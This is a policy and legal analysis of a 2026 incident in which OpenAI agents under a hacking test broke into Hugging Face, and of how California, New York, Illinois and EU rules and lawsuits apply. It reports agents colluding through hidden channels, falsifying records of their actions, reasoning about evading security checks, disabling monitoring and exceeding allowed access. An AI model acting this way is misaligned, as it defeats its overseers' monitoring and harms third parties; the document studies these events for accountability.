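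OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company used only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, also took part. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits, examined the agents' behaviour. They reported that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

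OpenAI had several warnings before the intrusion. Most of the dates below come from its own account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the alert of 27 June.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and staff on call decide that the test can continue |
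| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, and soon resumes testing |
| 10 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose models were responsible |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

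In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) later found that its agents had also used four accounts on other companies' services. The intrusion injured nobody, and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

### California's definition, element by element

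*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that OpenAI was arguably not required to report the intrusion under California's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds of incident in that definition require actual harm (death, injury or a full catastrophe), so they did not apply.

That leaves deception, which has three elements: the model must have deceived its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

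In July, outsiders could not tell whether the models had hidden anything. Arnold and Llerena thought that bypassing OpenAI's restrictions might count as deception, but that the models might also have just used every available means to solve the task. The August evidence made deception much more plausible. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained falsified entries, although all the examples they found were small trials. The agents also often reasoned about evading automated security checks, including OpenAI's, but very rarely about evading humans.

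OpenAI would have a weak argument if it claimed that fooling software is not the same as deceiving a developer, because a company running tens of thousands of agents has to monitor them largely with software. It could argue more persuasively that the agents did not undermine any actual monitoring, because they falsified records to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed was checking how they had solved the task. But that argument would not cover their attempts to get past real security checks.

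The second element is easier. SB 53 excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability on assigned targets. Wijk and colleagues also found that the instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness in its target, and that agents often acknowledged they were doing something unintended. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

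The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest element to establish. Arnold and Llerena noted that most improvements in AI capabilities increase the potential consequences of a model's actions, and that this intrusion fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. A month later, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that current capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". After that statement, the company would find it awkward to argue that the incident showed no material increase in risk.

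OpenAI would still have some good arguments that it did not have to report the incident. It has locked away the research model, and in a later test, the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT made models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. SB 53 also gives no baseline for measuring an increase in risk. The August facts strengthened the case for a mandatory report but did not settle it.

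OpenAI held the agents' records before anyone else saw them, so it may have had a duty to report while outsiders still thought it did not. Arnold and Llerena object more generally that the definition requires a developer to establish that its model was deceptive, and that the risk has increased, before it owes officials a report meant to help them find out such things.

### The position of Cal OES

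At a joint hearing of two California Assembly committees on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, whether the state had received any reports through its SB 53 portal. According to CalMatters' transcript, Snow did not answer directly. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He had already told the committees that the state knew about the incidents from voluntary public disclosure.

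Snow did not say which part of the definition OpenAI's case did not meet. In her question, Bauer-Kahan listed computing power, spending, 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion in damage. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for the hearing, describes the law as covering incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither the question nor the paper mentions deception, the only kind of incident that might have applied. Cal OES may have considered deception in private, but nothing in Snow's testimony indicates that it did.

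OpenAI did not offer a legal view either. John Lindsay, who works on security there, told the committees he could not classify the incident until the investigation was over and offered to follow up afterwards. Snow gave his answer 16 days before OpenAI and the outside researchers published their findings.

Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of the law, and it would be a good reason not to report an ordinary theft of customer data from an AI company. But it is a weak argument for not reporting these incidents, which Snow himself had described as the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models breaking into the live systems of uninvolved businesses on their own. He also told legislators that Cal OES was still evaluating the law's thresholds and would work with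 them if the thresholds needed to change.

A mandatory report might have added little, because Cal OES asks for few details. Bauer-Kahan said the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

### Senator Wiener's claim about SB 1047

Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident because there were "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He had told KQED in July that SB 1047's successor, SB 53, was strong but that the work was not done.

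He is probably right about reporting. SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in any of several ways, including a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. Both describe what happened at OpenAI. The bill did not require deception or an injury. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had demonstrably increased, but it would have had one main argument instead of three.

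It is much less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the intrusion. The bill prohibited using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm but, according to LegiPlex's summary, it exempted training and "reasonable evaluation". A test of hacking ability is an evaluation, so the state would have had to argue that OpenAI's precautions were too weak for this one to be reasonable.

The bill would have required a safety protocol and shutdown capability before training, and annual audits from January 2026. These requirements might have helped more. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that mandatory audits and further duties could have started to address this sort of incident. But an annual audit might not have been finished by July, and an auditor could easily have missed a weakness that OpenAI's engineers did not know about.

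### New York's law and the EU code

New York's RAISE Act was not in force in July. Arnold and Llerena note that its final text defines a critical safety incident exactly as California's SB 53 does. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, uses the same definition, so the same doubt about catastrophic risk would have arisen under all three laws.

The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 would probably have covered the intrusion, because its wider definition, like SB 1047's, did not require deception or an injury. That version was replaced in March, four months before the intrusion. DFS could restore some of the lost coverage through its power to consider additional reporting requirements.

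Under the EU code, which OpenAI has signed, the intrusion best fits the category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which includes cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents reached live systems and took credentials, which suggests the breach was serious, though OpenAI might dispute that. The category for serious harm to property fits less well, because the agents mainly copied data. Even if Hugging Face counted as critical infrastructure, it kept operating, so there was no irreversible disruption.

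It is less clear whether an unreleased model is covered. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the main model. But signatories of the code accept duties that cover a model's development as well as its release.

OpenAI could not rely on the exemption alone, because one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It repeated one of the break-in methods and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. A model's indirect involvement is enough under the code. OpenAI could argue that Sol's activity was also research because it was testing the model without its usual filters, but accepting that argument would let a developer avoid reporting real damage to an outsider by calling the activity a test.

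The deadlines below assume that OpenAI became aware of the incident on 20 July, when it made the connection with Hugging Face.

| Rules | Would OpenAI have had to report? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Arguable, with most doubt about catastrophic risk | 4 August |
| RAISE Act, final text, had it been in force | Arguable, for the same reason | 23 July |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text, had it been in force | Probably | 23 July |
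| SB 1047, had Newsom signed it | Probably | 23 July |
| EU code | Probably for Sol, less clear for the research model | 25 July |

OpenAI went public on 21 July, before any of these deadlines and soon after it understood what had happened. It had been slow between late May and 19 July, but none of these rules clearly required it to tell an authority about the first warning signs. The EU code, for example, doesn't require a separate report of a near miss.

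The EU deadline would also have fallen eight days before the Commission gained the power to fine developers. Since reports to the AI Office are confidential, the public might not know whether OpenAI had filed one.

### What OpenAI chose to disclose

OpenAI's first statement was short. Three days later, Helen Toner, head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called on the company to share "far more details" so that others could learn from the incident, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI added updates in late July, discussed the incident at a security conference in August and published a full technical report on 26 August.

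The public learned far more from these disclosures than Cal OES would have learned from an SB 53 report. The disclosures included the timeline, the models involved and an account of how the agents had cooperated. OpenAI also admitted that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests, and that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

OpenAI also gave access to METR and Redwood Research. Their researchers spent six days at the company, spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, a benefit they valued at about $400,000.

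OpenAI set the limits of their work:

- The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. It left out the warning signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.
- The researchers agreed to answer seven questions, six of which resembled questions they had previously proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.
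- They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company had investigated and fixed the problem properly.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a high-level description of the terms. The researchers wrote that, except where they noted it, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

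They also could not run the main model themselves. There was so much material that they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read most of it. They found no case of Sol lying to them, but could not rule it out.

Wijk and colleagues considered this an excellent precedent for outside investigation, and they learned a great deal about the agents, but they could not judge the company. Calvin told Mission Local that their report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". A compliance auditor would have started with what OpenAI had known and when, which Calvin said remained an open question.

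### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that the company had found three cases in which its models broke into real organisations' systems. An outside company that ran the tests had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet, so the models reached these systems without escaping from it. The organisations had names very similar to those of the fictional targets.

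Meta then disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company after a similar mistake. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). The same security firm, Irregular, was running the tests at Meta and Google.

California's definition fits these cases even less well than it fits OpenAI's, because a model that reaches the internet through a connection left open by mistake does not need to deceive its developer. Guru also said that one of the models in Anthropic's cases was not a frontier model, which would put that case outside the law. She suggested that legislators consider lowering the computing power threshold.

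The later cases also show that, when disclosure is voluntary, a company can be open about one incident, especially after the victim has gone public, and say nothing for months about another. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal that one of its agents had got into a government health statistics portal on 18 June. Mission Local cited a Reuters report tying OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

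### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as the first major developer to do so. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company called for "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents". OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

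OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company made that estimate after the intrusion, when it knew what to look for, so the estimate may be optimistic.

The proposal also covers only attacks on third parties, so it would not apply to the agents' takeover of a research cluster inside OpenAI between 13 and 19 July, which may be more worrying for anyone concerned about models escaping control. It would require monitoring, but officials would learn what the monitoring had found only if legislators also widened the duty to report. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a law on 3 August that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

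Some people suspect that OpenAI wants the rules to hold back its competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, said that the cost of staff and monitoring could create a "moat" around established companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). OpenAI made much the same argument a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state rules, telling Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but that "early-stage teams often cannot". OpenAI reports that its own new safeguards have been expensive and have delayed its research.

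The suspicion is reasonable, but the effect would depend on who had to comply. If legislators applied the monitoring duty only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, most start-ups would be exempt, and the burden would fall on OpenAI's large rivals, which can afford it. Kimura himself accepted that the rules could both protect OpenAI's position and be necessary.

OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, which left little time to act on it. Calvin welcomed the proposal because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers. He also found OpenAI's talk of supporting SB 53 "a little funny", given how the company had behaved during the legislative debate over the bill.

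### Proposed repairs and their costs

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report some events before anyone is harmed. Developers would always report theft of a model or loss of control. They would also report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Under such a rule, with California's 15-day deadline, the forbidden internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in late May could have led to a report by mid-June, about a month before the intrusion. That assumes the staff would have passed it on. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

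A broad duty to report unexpected behaviour could overwhelm Cal OES with trivial cases, as METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests. It could also produce very few reports if companies decided that cheating was no longer unexpected. Arnold and Llerena would keep the reports short and let an agency change the list of reportable events by regulation, which is quicker than passing a new law but gives companies less certainty.

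A narrower rule could apply whenever a model gains unauthorised access to an outsider's systems. It would be easy to apply and, provided it did not depend on computing power, would have covered the incidents at Hugging Face, Anthropic, Meta and Google, but not the warnings in May.

SB 53's duty to report incidents already covers unreleased frontier models, but officials get little regular information about them. Arnold and Llerena propose periodic reports on these models, with minimum requirements for the underlying risk assessments so that companies cannot reduce what they have to report by doing less assessment.

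Periodic reports would spare companies a rush of paperwork before each release. But a state agency would then hold descriptions of the most capable models, and a leak could do serious damage. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise some of the information. They also want states to share what they learn with federal officials, who have more expertise in national security, and they favour exchanges with allies. Sharing the reports with more agencies would make them harder to keep secret.

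Arnold and Llerena also propose letting officials demand details, such as how secure the test environment was, what instructions the models had, how long detection took, and when the company told the victims. Legislators cannot write every such question into a statute, so an agency needs the power to investigate after an event. Answering its questions could take engineers away from stopping an attack, so Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a full report once the company has the incident under control, much as the EU code provides.

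With that power, Cal OES could have asked OpenAI why its staff let the test continue after the 27 June alert. The outside researchers had agreed not to examine that kind of question.

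## Investigations and the federal challenge, August to December 2026

By October 2026, the European Commission and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, were asking OpenAI the kind of question that Cal OES could not ask. The Commission was acting under the AI Act, and Bonta under general powers that are much older than SB 53. In November, Bonta took the company to court. Meanwhile, both state disclosure laws faced a federal threat, because President Trump wanted to replace state AI rules with a single, lighter national standard.

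### What each authority can demand

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let the Commission put pressure on a developer in steps. It can first request documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. It can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access to the model, including its source code.

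If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers for giving incomplete or misleading answers to these requests, or for refusing access to a model, even if the model itself complies with the rules.

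| Authority | What it can demand | What it can do next |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, information and access to the model | Order changes, restrict or withdraw the model, impose fines |
| Cal OES | The incident reports and internal-use summaries that SB 53 requires | Pass incident reports to other officials |
| California Attorney General | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Ask a court for penalties and orders |
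| DFS, from January 2027 | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, disclosure statements and anything it adds by rule | Charge a daily fine over disclosure statements, refer other matters to the Attorney General |
| New York Attorney General | Documents and testimony, by subpoena, under a general law on business fraud and illegality | Ask a court for penalties and orders |

Neither state law lets an official test a model. California's Attorney General can demand records, but SB 53 doesn't expressly let Cal OES give him the internal-use summaries from which his staff would learn which records to request.

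### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

By mid-October, the AI Office was investigating both companies because their agents had hacked other organisations, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how the companies contain and test their models. It also asked for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

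The location of the victims matters because the AI Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market. A breach that affected only American companies would be weaker evidence of such a risk, although the same model could also attack European companies. OpenAI's agents reportedly hijacked a German website in May, which would help the Commission show a risk to the EU market.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Neither investigation had formally begun when Stanciuc's article appeared on 6 December.

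#### The research exemption

In October, lawyers questioned whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, because both happened during testing and the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Read literally, the Act would not require a company to explain itself to the Commission if it lost control of a model during a dangerous test, as long as it never meant to release that model.

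People familiar with the Commission's plans made the opposing argument to Bloomberg, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support, because it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would have little effect if the exemption covered everything before release.

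That argument is strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. It is harder to make for the research model, because the Act's duties apply to companies that place a model on the market. OpenAI accepted broader duties by signing the code of practice, but those can't extend the Act's scope. For Anthropic, the argument depends largely on which of the models in its tests customers could already use.

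The Commission could also point out that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the agents reached the live systems of real companies. This argument looks weak, because the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI intended its agents to stay inside the simulation.

The attack on Hugging Face also came before the Commission could impose fines, and during the year in which it had promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith. Both companies could object to a fine for what happened before 2 August, but hardly to one for a misleading answer in October or for weak containment that continued into the autumn.

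### From subpoena to lawsuit in California

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. He was also monitoring AI companies' compliance with California law more broadly, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the subpoena sought information about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

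On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He also accuses the company of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

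A company that resists a subpoena from the Attorney General faces no automatic fine, and the state has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, whereas the Commission can punish an incomplete answer directly. By suing, Bonta gained another way to get the records, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. This process is slow, and OpenAI can contest each demand.

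#### What Bonta alleges

Bonta's central claim is that the attack was foreseeable. He argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. He blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. The state makes these allegations "on information and belief" and has yet to prove them.

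Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But in the August report, OpenAI described its own security alert on 19 July and wrote that it linked the alert to Hugging Face the next day. The difference matters for the claim about poor monitoring, and OpenAI's internal messages from that week should show which account is right.

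Bonta writes that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Without a definition of losing control, that count could include both trivial and serious cases. SB 53's loss-of-control category covers only incidents that cause death or bodily injury, so a developer could have 80 harmless ones without having to report any to Cal OES under that category. Bonta's office, which has general investigative powers, obtained information that SB 53 was not designed to make developers disclose.

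Bonta also cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This comes closer to SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident than the July attack did, because the agents were doing internal work rather than taking a test. But OpenAI would have had to report it under SB 53 only if an agent had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

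OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. Anthropic, Google and Meta had similar incidents, which partly supports his reply, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the subpoenas.

#### Why the case rests on older laws

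The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two legal grounds on its title page, neither of which is SB 53. One is the state's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other is the law that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, a condition that endangers or interferes with a whole community.

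Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up profits from the practices he calls risky. He could get little of this under SB 53, because the law doesn't forbid dangerous tests and its section on penalties provides only for monetary ones.

The unfair competition law also makes it easier to challenge a misleading statement. The state has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, but doesn't have to connect the statement to a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 could still be relevant to the case, because a practice that breaks another law can also break the unfair competition law. Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. If those policies were part of the framework it published for California, failing to follow them would also violate SB 53.

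The nuisance claim is riskier. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a ruling that paint companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint they knew was harmful. In 2021 a judge in Orange County rejected a nuisance claim against opioid makers. Lead paint was still on the walls of houses when the court ruled, whereas OpenAI can argue that it has locked away the model and fixed the environment. Bonta would answer that the company is still developing and testing more capable models.

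Bonta has another source of leverage over OpenAI, which he gained in 2025 when the company needed his office's cooperation to restructure. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) announced concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety and use its charitable assets for their intended purpose. The agreement gives him a reason, independent of any AI statute, to ask how OpenAI handles safety. It binds only OpenAI, so he couldn't use it after a similar incident at Google or Meta.

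### No known penalty under SB 53

By early December 2026, there were no publicly known fines under SB 53 or lawsuits seeking its penalties. The Attorney General had received at least one more call to bring a case. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times.

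The accusation concerns the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign risk tiers from one to three. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI assigned no risk tiers in the system cards for these three releases.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had evaluated the models under its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework and placed Astra in the highest category for cyberattacks. The company describes the newer document as explaining how its practices fit the legal requirements. That could be an adequate answer on cyberattacks, where readers can find an assessment under a different name, but it is a poor one on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess as a category.

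This is a stronger case than the group's February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which depended on an ambiguous sentence and on whether a model could work alone for long periods. The Attorney General could ask OpenAI which tier it gave each model and when. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it probably broke its framework. If it assigned them but left them out of the system cards, he would have to argue that a summary of the company's risk assessments should have included them.

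Even if he won on all three releases, the penalty could not exceed $3 million unless a court found further violations. That may help explain why a busy office would put its lawyers on the larger case. But enforcing a clear promise would also give every other large developer a reason to check its own framework against its system cards.

### The executive order against state AI laws

Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. A president can't repeal a state law by order. Trump instead directed federal agencies to attack state AI laws in several ways:

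- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department was to list the state laws it considered onerous, and to deny some federal broadband money to the states that had them.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress.

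Trump told the Commerce Department to look for laws that make AI developers disclose or report information in ways that violate the Constitution, particularly the First Amendment. The amendment's protection of free speech covers companies, protecting them from censorship and from some laws that force them to speak.

In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X, the social media company, against a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar material. The judges thought the law forced companies to give opinions on contested subjects. A developer could make the same objection to SB 53, since people disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and what a company should do about it.

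The state would reply that a safety framework describes the company's own testing and products, and courts have long accepted laws that require businesses to disclose facts about what they sell. SB 53 also leaves the content of the framework largely to the company. This vagueness weakens the law as a safety measure, but it makes it harder to argue that California is dictating what companies say. The incident reports should be even easier to defend, because they resemble the notices that companies already send officials after data breaches.

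The order also invited suits claiming that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. Such claims have been difficult to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost. SB 53 treats developers in California and elsewhere alike. Its weak point is that, unlike New York's law, it has no clause limiting it to models developed or sold in the state.

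An FCC standard would also face a legal challenge. Congress gave the agency authority over communications by wire and radio, and the FCC would have to persuade a court that this authority covers training a language model.

Both state laws survived the order's first year. In early December 2026, SB 53 was in force and New York was registering developers for January.

### Replacing the state laws or adding to them

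Congress has much more power over the state laws than the president does, but it has been reluctant to use it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House tried again in March 2026, recommending that Congress pass a national law that would override state laws that unduly burden AI and stop states from regulating AI development. States could still enforce general fraud and consumer protection laws.

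A law like that would probably override SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both specifically regulate AI developers. Its effect on Bonta's lawsuit is harder to predict. He is relying on general laws, which the White House proposed to leave in place, but he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models. OpenAI could argue that such an order would amount to regulating AI development.

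Federal legislators could instead set a minimum and let states go further. Whether they do matters more than the details of the national standard. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred stricter state laws, New York would lose its 72-hour deadline, DFS would lose its power to add reporting duties, and no state could require outside audits. If SB 53 became a federal minimum, New York would lose nothing and developers in other states would take on the same duties as those in California. Americans for Responsible Innovation had a ban on stricter state laws in mind when it argued in 2025 that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard.

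Companies have their own reason to want a national law, because one set of rules is cheaper to follow than several. Sam Altman called for federal regulation on 14 September, the day the Midas Project's accusation became public, and Anthropic's chief executive did so in November. There was still no agreement on who such a law should cover. David Sacks, for example, objected to a threshold of 10^25 operations.

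Meanwhile, Trump had turned to voluntary measures. Duball reported on 2 October that companies were beginning to adopt the president's new "self-regulatory safety framework". The Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, the same companies that the White House wanted to protect from the states.

### Federal reporting in place of state reporting

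California's legislators anticipated a national rule in one area, the reporting of critical safety incidents. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow instead of the state's reporting rules. The federal document's reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.

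For the substitution to take effect, Cal OES must first adopt a regulation designating the federal document, and the developer must then declare to Cal OES that it intends to follow that document. After that, California treats the developer as complying with the state's incident rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones. A developer that fails to meet the federal rules violates SB 53. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions, for example because a new administration relaxes it.

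The clause covers only incident reports. A developer that used it would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports and send Cal OES its internal-use summaries. The clause therefore does little to help a company that mainly objects to the cost of writing different documents for different governments. It does make conflicts over incident reporting less likely, because a company facing two incompatible rules could follow the federal one.

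California could get less information as a result. Unlike New York, it doesn't require a copy of each federal report, so Cal OES might learn of an incident in San Francisco from federal officials or the news.

Because SB 53 mentions guidance documents, even a voluntary federal standard could qualify. If Trump's framework included incident reporting as strict as California's, Cal OES could designate it, and developers could choose to follow it instead of the state's rules. A company that chose the framework and then ignored it would be breaking California law. Bonta could then sue a large developer for failing to report an incident, even though the federal government had no power to require the report.

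## Outside audits return to state law, July to September 2026

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Legislators in California and New York had each cut an audit clause from their bills in 2025. The clause met little resistance in Illinois. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, with final passage 18 days after the first floor amendment was filed.

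Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois act as using the same core template as the California and New York laws. The thresholds, the framework and the transparency report come from California's law, while the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the disclosure statement and the fee resemble New York's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until 1 January 2028.

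### What an Illinois auditor checks

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10. That section requires the developer to follow its framework, publish transparency reports, send the state summaries of internal-use assessments, limit redactions to what is necessary and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in section 15, so the audit would cover incident reporting only if the developer had made promises about incidents in its framework.

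This is a compliance audit, and the auditor does not have to test any model. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls it "relatively modest" for that reason and describes it as a check on whether a developer follows its own published framework. That description is slightly too narrow, because section 10 also bans misleading statements. Suppose a company's transparency report states that its model gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons. An auditor could hardly confirm that this was not misleading without reading the test results, though nobody would have to repeat the tests.

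An audit like this could settle disputes that outsiders can't. In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing three models without assigning them the risk tiers promised in its framework. An auditor could ask for the dated record of each decision. If no records existed, the auditor would have to report a material deviation and explain the company's reasons.

A vague framework would still be hard to audit. Illinois copied California's wording, which requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each matter. California's legislators removed an audit clause from SB 53 that would have required the auditor to identify passages too unclear to check, and Illinois has no such requirement. The NYU center argues that the audits will work only if developers publish concrete frameworks.

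The auditor has more freedom when judging the company's internal controls. The report must assess them in detail, including whether the company has given real power to the senior staff responsible for compliance. SB 1047 had a very similar requirement. An auditor could use this part of the report to criticise a company that had fully followed a weak framework.

### Who may audit, and with what access

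An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accountancy firm that had worked with such specialists could therefore qualify without a licence or the state's approval. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the act does not name any.

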